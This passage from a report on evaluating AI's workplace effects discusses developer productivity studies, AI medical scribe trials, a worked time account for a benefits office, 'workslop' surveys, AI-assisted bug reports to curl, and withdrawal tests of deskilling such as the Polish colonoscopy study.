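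The 19% figure is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have long since surpassed. They were also working on mature projects that averaged over a million lines of code and that they knew extremely well, and fewer than half had used the AI code editor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The more durable finding is that experienced developers misjudged, by about 40 percentage points, how AI had affected the time taken by work they had just done.

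METR began another study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so METR could not rule out from these results alone that AI made no difference.

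METR thinks the real savings were larger, because some developers in this experiment refused to work without AI and others held back tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this view. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, the average is too low by an unknown amount.

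Timing the work had also become harder. Many developers now use AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs on their own. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 45 minutes, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task has taken an hour by the clock and fifteen minutes of the developer's attention. If the other work is also a task in the experiment, adding up the clock times counts those 45 minutes twice. With several agents running, a developer may not be able to say how long any one task took. An evaluator can instead ask developers to report their minutes of attention, or measure what a person finishes in a week rather than timing single tasks.

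METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the agents' transcripts as another option. METR has also considered running shorter and better-paid experiments, setting the tasks itself instead of letting developers choose them, and randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This last design stops developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI, and it needs far more participants to detect the same effect.

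In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers that measured speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that now take little time but are not very important. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon and count the extra time it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though they would never have built it without AI.

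METR distrusts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR was able to check the public output of two of them and concluded that both were overstating the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed had replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Still, developers clearly value these tools more in 2026 than they did a year earlier, and that probably reflects at least some real benefit.

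### A gain that survived measurement

The clearest evidence of a net saving comes from AI scribes, although the saving is smaller than advertising suggests. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors using the scribes reviewed and edited the drafts themselves, so the time spent on each note should include most of the checking.

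AI scribes save a modest amount of time per note. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average note took 4 minutes 30 seconds before Nabla and 3 minutes 49 seconds with it, a saving of 41 seconds. But doctors who worked as usual also got 18 seconds faster, and without that comparison the researchers would have credited Nabla with nearly twice its effect. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes the same pattern in a larger group of 3,442 physicians, where time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for everyone else.

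Microsoft had publicised a saving of five minutes per consultation for DAX, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap*. Before the trial, the UCLA doctors in the Nabla and comparison groups spent less time than that on a whole note. Microsoft's figure may cover more than the note, but a buyer would want to know what else it includes. The UCLA doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so Nabla probably saved more time per visit when it was used than the average suggests. Doctors with either scribe also reported less burnout and a lighter task load, though these were secondary results. The doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they had to keep checking the notes.

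A second randomised trial found a larger saving. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises this trial, by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 practitioners using an AI scribe called Abridge spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day on documentation. The same review describes an emergency department that already had human scribes, where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. An AI scribe can therefore save a doctor time compared with typing but take more of the doctor's time than a human scribe would. A full account would also include the human scribe's wages and hours.

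Logs from computer systems allow much larger studies. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study at five American hospitals that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. The scribe users spent 16 minutes a day less on documentation, but only 13 minutes less in the electronic record system as a whole. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers, who suggest that some of the saved time went to other work, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy and answering patients' messages. After-hours work did not change significantly, and the scribe users saw about one extra patient every two days.

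Neither these clinicians nor the doctors in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which found a saving of 73 seconds per patient, were randomly assigned. Doctors who choose when to turn on a scribe may use it only for simple cases. The researchers adjusted for the severity of the patient's condition and other factors, but logs rarely include everything that makes a case difficult.

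Logs can also overstate documentation time because they often record how long a note is open. If a doctor takes a phone call with the note on the screen, the call is counted as documentation. To avoid this problem, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) used time-and-motion observation at Singapore General Hospital. Five trained observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians and timed each activity as it happened. Documentation took 5.3 minutes without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it, including the time spent waiting for the draft, reviewing it, editing it and copying it into the record.

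The total time per patient was 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the scribe, clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, compared with 70% without it. The scribe would therefore do little to shorten the queue, but many patients would consider the extra attention an improvement. The nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed, so the result probably shows the scribe at its best. The observers also counted waiting, checking and copying together as documentation. They would need to time each task separately to account for the time the system takes, because a faster computer would shorten the waiting but not the checking.

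### A month of measurement at the benefits office

The benefits office is in a better position than METR to run a random trial, because caseworkers don't choose which claims arrive. As each file is completed, a random draw could decide whether the caseworker gets a draft or writes the letter unaided. Four weeks would give about 800 letters, or about 400 in each group. Caseworkers would separately record the minutes they spent preparing the file, writing, checking and correcting. A draft they threw away would still count in the drafts group, with all the time they spent on it.

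This measurement will not be perfect. Caseworkers may pick up phrases from the drafts and write their own letters faster, which would make the system look less useful than it is. A caseworker who suspects that the manager wants to cut a job has a reason to take longer over the drafts. The evaluator can compare the recorded minutes with the times when caseworkers opened and closed each file, and sit beside each caseworker for a morning to see what gets logged as work. The last step is a short survey, which should ask caseworkers whether an hour of checking is more tiring than an hour of writing, since only they can say, and should not ask how many minutes they save.

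Comparing four weeks of the system's drafts with letters caseworkers write themselves will also show how the time saved varies by type of claim. An average saving of nine minutes could combine a saving of fifteen minutes on simple renewals with a loss of time on claims involving lodgers, irregular wages or a disputed tenancy. If so, the office could keep using the drafts for renewals and have caseworkers write the other letters themselves.

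### What people do with the minutes

If a system saves 20 hours a week, we also need to know what happened to those hours. The best data on this come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including office clerks, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours up to December 2024.

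Of the workers who used chatbots, 85% said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots in workplaces where the employer did not promote them, compared with about 17% in workplaces where the employer did. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work. For example, legal professionals wrote policies on AI use, and many teachers had begun trying to detect chatbot-written homework.

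Humlum and Vestergaard then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

The savings workers reported may still have been real. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and starts on the next one works the same hours for the same pay. But the records would look the same if checking had taken the whole hour, so they can't be used to work out how much time chatbots saved. They also depend on what employers report, and probably miss time spent prompting at lunch or at home. And they stop at the end of 2024, before most offices had anything like the agents that METR's developers were using a year later.

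The benefits office can find out more simply by asking caseworkers each week which tasks take more of their time now that the letters take less. They might be returning calls sooner or clearing a backlog of appeals. They might also be spending the time on claims the system cannot read, which would mean the office had undercounted the time the system takes.

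## Tracing work passed to colleagues, customers and volunteers

The benefits office gains 20 hours a week of caseworkers' time. Anything wrong or unclear in a letter then takes up the time of a colleague or a claimant. To find that time, an evaluator has to follow the letters after they leave the caseworkers' desks.

AI makes it easier to pass work on because writing now takes so little effort. Writing a ten-page report without AI took far longer than reading it, so the writer had a reason to keep it short and work out what they meant. With AI, the writer can produce ten pages in a minute without reading them, but the reader still needs half an hour. The sender's performance figures improve, and sometimes the recipient's do too. If muddled letters bring more calls to the office, the telephone team will answer more calls a week and may look more productive.

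### Adding other people to the account

Suppose 16 of the week's 200 letters come back to the office through the telephone team. Each takes 40 minutes to handle, because somebody has to take the call, open the file, ask the caseworker which rule the system applied and ring the claimant back. That is 10.7 hours of rework, so the employer's gain falls from 20 hours to 9.3. Suppose also that ten claimants each spend 30 minutes putting things right, by finding payslips, waiting on the phone or sending documents again. Subtracting those five unpaid hours leaves an overall gain of 4.3 hours.

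| Line in the account | Who gains or bears it | Hours a week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | Caseworkers | +30 | +30 |
| Checking drafts, 3 minutes each | Caseworkers | −10 | +20 |
| Rework on 16 letters, 40 minutes each | Telephone team | −10.7 | +9.3 |
| Putting things right, 10 people, 30 minutes each | Claimants, unpaid | −5 | +4.3 |

A manager who wants to know whether the system pays for itself needs only the first three lines. Thirty returned letters a week, at 40 minutes each, would use up the employer's whole gain, even if every letter were correct. The last total is rougher because it treats paid and unpaid hours as the same, and it doesn't show how the hours are spread. Five hours lost by one person with little English is worse than half an hour lost by each of ten people, so the evaluator should report the longest times as well as the sum.

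Only the extra work belongs in the account, because letters that caseworkers wrote themselves also led to calls. If 12 of the 16 letters would have come back anyway, the system added four, and the employer gains 17.3 hours.

### Following the letters

The office can separate the extra work from the rest by extending the trial in which a random draw decides whether a caseworker gets a draft. It marks each file with its group and keeps the mark until the time limit for an appeal has passed. The evaluator then counts four things in each group:

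- queries, meaning a claimant's first contact about a letter;
- repeat contacts, where the same person gets in touch again about the same letter, presumably because the first answer didn't settle the matter;
- returns, where another team sends the file back to the caseworker;
- appeals.

The telephone team has to note the letter's reference number on every call, or nobody can match the calls to the letters. With about 400 letters in each group, only a large difference will be convincing. If 32 of the letters with drafts come back and 12 of the others do, the drafts are probably responsible. A result of 32 against 24 could easily be due to chance.

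These counts miss everyone who never contacts the office. The evaluator should also draw perhaps 40 letters at random, including some that seem to have caused no trouble, and ring the claimants a few weeks later. Starting from complaints would reveal the worst cases but miss the charity volunteer who sorted things out so well that nobody complained. "What did you do after the letter arrived?" is a better opening question than "Did the letter cause you any problems?" The evaluator can then ask who helped and how long it took, and, if the claimant agrees, put the same questions to the helper. It is better to wait until the end to mention which letters began as AI drafts, because people who suspect AI may judge a letter more harshly.

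A claimant who gives up adds no time to the account. If an error in a letter leaves someone £30 a month short and they never query it, the account looks better than if they had spent an hour getting it corrected. The evaluator should list the money people lose as well as the minutes they spend.

### What recipients complain about

Researchers can question colleagues more easily than claimants. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer et al. (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. They asked survey respondents what they considered good and bad professional practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". Of the roughly 990 who answered, 187 (18.9%) described work being passed to the recipient, who had to verify claims, sort through padding or redo the job. One objected to colleagues who answered a question by pasting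 in an AI's reply, since the person asking had probably tried that already. Another said a colleague had used AI to summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

The 18.9% is the share of people who raised this without being prompted. The figure does not measure how often this happens, because the question was about manners rather than recent work. Nearly 64% said that senders should read and check AI-supported work before passing it on. Choudhuri and colleagues also describe effort that few time logs would include. When senders don't explain how they handled the AI's output, readers search it for signs that a person has looked at it. The researchers say a note reading "please verify" makes this worse because it explicitly passes the checking to the reader.

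Senders are not always to blame. One respondent said that everyone, including the respondent, put their work through AI because the company told them to. An evaluator who hears this should ask what managers measure and reward before concluding that staff are careless.

### How much workslop there is

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. Fortune (2025) credits the word to researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month, and that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. More than half admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop. Each incident took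 an average of 1 hour 51 minutes to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

The summary gives the sample as 1,004 people in the text and 1,150 in a footnote. Fortune noted that the survey was still running, which may explain the difference. The summary doesn't include the question behind the 40% or the calculation behind the $186. At $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees, the annual cost would be $22.3 million. The published $9 million is about 40% of that, so the $186 must apply only to people who received workslop. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.4 hours a month spent dealing with workslop. That is just under two incidents and would value an hour at about $55.

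More seriously, the calculation counts the recipient's time and ignores the sender's. Respondents said an incident took them about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If the sender would have spent 91 minutes and the recipient spends 111, the company has lost 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent on prompting. On that basis, the $9 million falls to roughly $1.6 million. The recipient has still lost nearly two hours, which is a good reason to list people separately in a time account.

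The hours are guesses from memory, and an infuriating incident is easier to remember than one that took five minutes to fix. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If two incidents a month make up 15.4% of the work someone receives, that person receives only about 13 pieces of work a month, which seems very few for a desk job.

Suspicion may push the numbers up further, because respondents reported what they believed was AI-generated, and recipients often can't tell. They may now blame AI for a sloppy report that they would once have blamed on a colleague. The survey has no figure for bad work before AI to compare with. One question BetterUp published, "How did receiving this work change your perception of your colleague?", invites people to report a change, although they could answer that there was none. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* also asks visitors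 to share their workslop stories for further research, which will mostly attract people who have one. Recipients who don't notice that a report is hollow won't mention it, which pushes the numbers down.

Later publications have added more description than measurement. Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’* summarises a follow-up by Kate Niederhoffer, Alexi Robichaux and Jeffrey Hancock, which used interviews as well as surveys and found damaged trust between colleagues. The survey it cites had 1,150 respondents, the same number as in 2025. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) repeats the $9 million figure and describes newer articles on "knowledge decay", in which poor AI output builds up in the information a company uses to make decisions. A survey by the software company Zapier, covered in Tech Newsday's *workers spend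 up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”*, seems to count time people spend refining their own AI output, which belongs with the user's own checking.

Workslop is clearly common enough for many people to recognise it, but a particular employer cannot work out from these surveys what it costs them.

### Records instead of memories

Software projects record who wrote, reviewed and revised each piece of code, so researchers can trace passed-on work without asking anyone to remember it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) does this for Microsoft's open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and propose changes to. In June 2021 the software-hosting site GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an AI coding assistant that supported only some programming languages. The study compares how activity changed in projects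 written mainly in those languages and in projects written in others.

Total output rose, so a manager who counted only the code produced would have seen a success. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more proposed changes, and proposals needed 2.4% more revision before a project accepted them. The experienced core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes themselves.

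The study infers who could use Copilot from the programming language, and it counts reviews rather than the time spent on them. A project may also benefit when its experts review more and write less. Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than today's tools, so newer submissions might need less repair. But developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI-assisted code added to reviewers' work. They blamed the number and size of submissions, quality problems, pressure to produce more, and authors who took too little care with their code. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing said it improved speed and quality, but they had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it.

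### Volunteers who sort bug reports

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, receive work from strangers, whereas reviewers in a company can at least complain to the person who sent the code. Curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the maintainers have to find out whether it is real. Membership of the six-person team that does this is unpaid, according to *curl 8.23.0*. However, support contracts with companies allow some maintainers, including the founder Daniel Stenberg, to work on curl full time.

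In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's reports to curl were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, for between 30 minutes and three hours each, so the team spent at least 30 hours on assessment for every genuine vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use them all. About three-quarters of the reports were neither AI slop nor genuine, so AI was only part of the problem. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", which the team often suspected of being AI but couldn't prove.

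Curl started paying for genuine reports in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws by the time it ended the payments on 1 February 2026. Reports improved sharply from March. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, although almost every report now involved AI. Better AI tools are probably the main reason, since people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may also have driven away some of the worst reporters.

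The workload grew anyway. Curl received 86 reports in 2024 and had received 140 by late November 2025, according to *Daniel's week* of November 28, 2025. *The pressure* (2026) reports that by May 2026 more than one arrived every day. A false report only has to be refuted, but for a true one somebody has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

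The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the month of July. Stenberg (2026) describes relief within days, a return to neglected work, and no known harm by the end of the month. They could hardly do this permanently, because a report in the autumn revealed a flaw serious enough for them to bring a release forward. Since 26 October the project has handled minor flaws in public, hoping that more people will share the work.

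In November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had chosen to join, sent the project 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. By Stenberg's count, five described vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, and three described things that were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. Few of the 41 real problems were likely to trouble a user, but each needed attention, and eleven still had no fix when Stenberg wrote.

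So curl's burden shifted from refuting bad reports to acting on good ones. An evaluator should record the two separately, because time spent on invented flaws is wasted, while time spent on real ones makes the software safer for everybody. But only a handful of people do this work, and most of the companies that benefit pay nothing. Stenberg had kept up support for paying customers through July, and no additional companies signed a contract.

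### Work that moves to customers and claimants

Patients took on this kind of work at the Thai clinics that tested Google's eye-screening system. When the system rejected a patient's photograph, the patient had to make a second journey on another day. If 20 in every 100 patients each lose a four-hour morning, they lose 80 hours in total, but the clinic records only 20 referrals. Australia's Robodebt scheme also passed work to welfare recipients, who had to find old payslips to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

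The evaluator can detect such a shift by listing the steps that staff took before the system arrived and asking who takes each one now. Suppose caseworkers used to ring an employer when a claimant's wages were unclear, and the system instead drafts a letter asking the claimant for proof. This saves staff a ten-minute call, but the claimant now has to make that call, then copy and post whatever the employer sends. The office may already have data on part of the claimant's time, because many telephone systems record how long callers waited, including those who hung up.

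### When the work moves the other way

AI can also reduce the work passed to others. Reports to curl now often include a reproducer, a small test that triggers the flaw. Stenberg says writing one was once among the hardest parts of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". Some reports also include a proposed fix. A few of the fixes in the November batch were almost exactly what curl needed, though most of the problems still took human effort to understand and repair.

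Claimants could also benefit by asking a chatbot to explain a letter, fill in a form or draft an appeal, much as guided chatbots helped American patients prepare for doctor's appointments. Suppose ten claimants a week each write an appeal in 40 minutes instead of three hours. Together they save 23 hours, more than the drafts save the caseworkers. If their appeals are longer and each takes an official 20 more minutes to read, officials spend an extra 3.3 hours, much less than the claimants save. Some people who would never have appealed may also get money the office owes them, and the office would have extra work correcting its own mistakes.

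This depends on the appeals being sound. An appeal based on a rule that doesn't exist wastes the claimant's time and the official's, much as reports of invented flaws in curl wasted time in 2025, and a claimant is less likely than a programmer to spot the problem. Better chatbots should make such appeals rarer, but when the reports to curl improved, the people reading them did not have less work.

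The 23 hours would also come from the claimants' chatbots, not the office's drafting system, so they should be left out of that system's account. The account should include any fall in calls that happens because the drafts are clearer than the caseworkers' own letters, and the random trial could detect such a fall. If 24 of every 200 letters written unaided came back, compared with only 16 of every 200 written with drafts, the drafts would save the telephone team 5.3 hours a week, and the employer's gain would be 25.3 hours instead of 9.3.

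## Testing whether people can still work without the system

A time account covers only the weeks when the system is running. The benefits office would save the same 20 hours a week even if none of its five caseworkers could still work out an award by hand. To find out whether they can, an evaluator has to take the system away and see what they do.

### Useful reliance and dependence

There is nothing wrong with relying on a system that helps. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at American veterans' hospitals. An AI device that points out possible growths significantly increased the share of examinations that found a growth, for doctors of all skill levels. A doctor who refused the device to maintain their unaided skills might miss growths that could become cancer.

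Unlike useful reliance, dependence leaves people unable or unwilling to work without the system, as with the developers who turned down METR's trial. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can ask what happens when the system is temporarily unavailable, when it is wrong, and when the organisation loses it permanently.

Each case requires different abilities. During an outage, caseworkers have to write letters themselves, and they can work slowly as long as the letters are sound. When a draft is wrong, they get no prompt to check the calculation, so they have to notice the problem themselves. If the supplier closes down or doubles its price, the office needs enough people who know the rules to do all the work and train others. A caseworker may cope well with an outage and still approve wrong drafts. Getting through a day's outage by posting letters late doesn't show how an office would manage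 for a year.

### Designing the test

A withdrawal test measures how well people work without a system, comparing those who have used it with those who have not, or the same people before and after use. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that the test should check whether the ability lasts over time and whether people can apply it to problems they have not seen before. A caseworker who has memorised the three most common kinds of claim would do well on a test made up of those, even if they could not handle others.

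Each of the simple comparisons has a weakness. If caseworkers do worse after a year with the drafts, the cause may be the drafts, or the housing rules may have become harder. If users do worse than non-users, the weaker caseworkers may have been keener to use the system. Measuring both groups twice deals with much of this:

*effect of use = change in users' scores − change in non-users' scores*

Suppose two of the five caseworkers get the drafts in January and the others wait until July. Everyone works out ten awards by hand in January and ten equally difficult ones in July. The two users fall from an average of nine correct to seven, and the three who waited fall from nine to eight because the rules changed in April. The drafts then account for only one of the users' two extra errors. With five people, one caseworker having a bad morning could produce the same result, so the office should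 treat it as a reason to investigate further. A national agency with hundreds of caseworkers could draw a firmer conclusion.

New recruits need a different comparison. Someone who has never worked out an award without a draft has no skill to lose, so their scores before and after may look steady. The evaluator should compare them with earlier recruits who had spent as long in the job but worked without the system, if the office kept records of how they performed.

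The test should record time and abandoned cases as well as correct answers. Repeating it after a few days of practice also helps. A caseworker who is back to their old speed by then was only out of practice and needs an occasional refresher, while one who is still struggling needs retraining.

### Safe ways to take the system away

Simulated cases are the safest method, because no claimant's rent depends on the result. The office can use old claims whose correct awards it knows, and supply drafts with planted errors for some of them to test whether caseworkers notice when the system is wrong. People who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, especially if a fifth of the drafts contain errors when the usual rate is one in twenty-five. Simulated cases therefore show what caseworkers can do at their best. To learn what they do in routine work, the supervisor could slip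 a few planted errors into the normal flow of drafts and stop those letters before they go out.

Scheduled unassisted work uses real claims. If the office has run the four-week random trial, it already has about 400 letters that caseworkers wrote themselves. It could continue on a small scale by withholding a few drafts a week and having a second caseworker check the letters. Because this also gives caseworkers regular practice, the results would be too optimistic for an office that never withholds a draft.

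In a planned outage, the office switches the system off for a day to see how it copes as an organisation, including whether anyone can find the old templates. It can then compare the extra time needed with the estimate from its time account. Without the system's drafts, each letter takes nine minutes longer to write but needs no three-minute check, so 40 letters should take four extra hours. If they take seven, the other three come from caseworkers' lost speed or general disorganisation, and somebody should sit with the caseworkers to find out which. The office should choose a quiet week, deal with urgent claims first and decide beforehand what would make it switch the system back on. A hospital should not do this where the AI is protecting patients and no adequate substitute is ready.

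Caseworkers also need to know what will happen to their scores. If they expect the manager to use the scores to decide whose job to cut, they have a strong reason to practise at home the night before.

### What happens after ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three small withdrawal tests with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In each test, the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI assistant, GPT-5, then took it away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

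One of the experiments used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Liu and colleagues analysed results from 168 people, after excluding those who failed an attention check or an easy first question. Participants who had used AI for the first five questions solved an average of 76% of the last three, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 8% of those last questions, compared with 1%. The researchers counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

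Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The effect can hardly be deskilling in the usual sense, because adults do not forget how to read in fifteen minutes. Skipping could explain at most about half of the 13-point gap. The rest may come from less careful reading, or from the other group having had more time to warm up.

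The other two experiments used fractions. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone beforehand. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and then took it away, so that both groups lost something from their screens. This time the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. That the better design found a much smaller effect is a good reason to be wary of withdrawal tests that lack a baseline measurement.

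How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. All these groups had scored similarly at the start, but the AI users chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may simply have been more willing to make an effort.

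Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months. The fraction experiments also paid people the same whether or not they answered correctly. A caseworker with a claimant waiting has a stronger reason not to skip a hard case. The most useful lesson for evaluators is to count cases people give up on separately from cases they get wrong, because practice may correct the errors without making anyone more willing to try.

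### Learning a job with AI at hand

People who are still learning have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made tools for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

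The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

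Debugging is also the skill developers most need for checking AI-written code. Similarly, a recruit at the benefits office who learns the housing rules by approving drafts may send correct letters from the first week without being able to recognise an incorrect one.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who handed everything to the assistant were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average for people without AI. The groups were very small, and the developers chose their own approach. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people would know after a year in the job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better one might not have changed the results much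 because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks.

Longer trials have had mixed results. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice work, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice work even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

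The drafts therefore need not harm the recruits' learning. The office could have recruits work out each award themselves and then compare their answer with the draft. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues that used AI in roughly this way. In it, 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved considerably.

The best evidence on dependence among ordinary chatbot users concerns students. Fan reports a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower. Of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, about 47% consisted of an instruction and a result with little discussion, which suggests that many students hand over the work. Such records cannot show what the students could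 do afterwards. An online learning platform with its own tests provides rare evidence of this. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could answer, did worse in supervised tests and did better in unsupervised ones. That pattern is hard to explain without AI, though the platform did not randomly assign anyone to use it. None of this establishes how many people would struggle to stop using a chatbot. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that only ten of some 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health.

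### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

The experiments above took place outside people's normal jobs. The best-known evidence from real work is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual quality measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

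In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics were taking part in a larger trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This created an unplanned withdrawal test. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the launch, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

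Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). This drop of about six percentage points means they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations.

Some of this could be luck, and a confidence interval shows how much. The first step is the standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically vary by chance:

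*√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points*

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points. The interval does not include zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the fall could be trivial or very large. This calculation treats every examination as independent, although the same 19 doctors did them all. Budzyń and colleagues ran a second analysis that allowed for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained.

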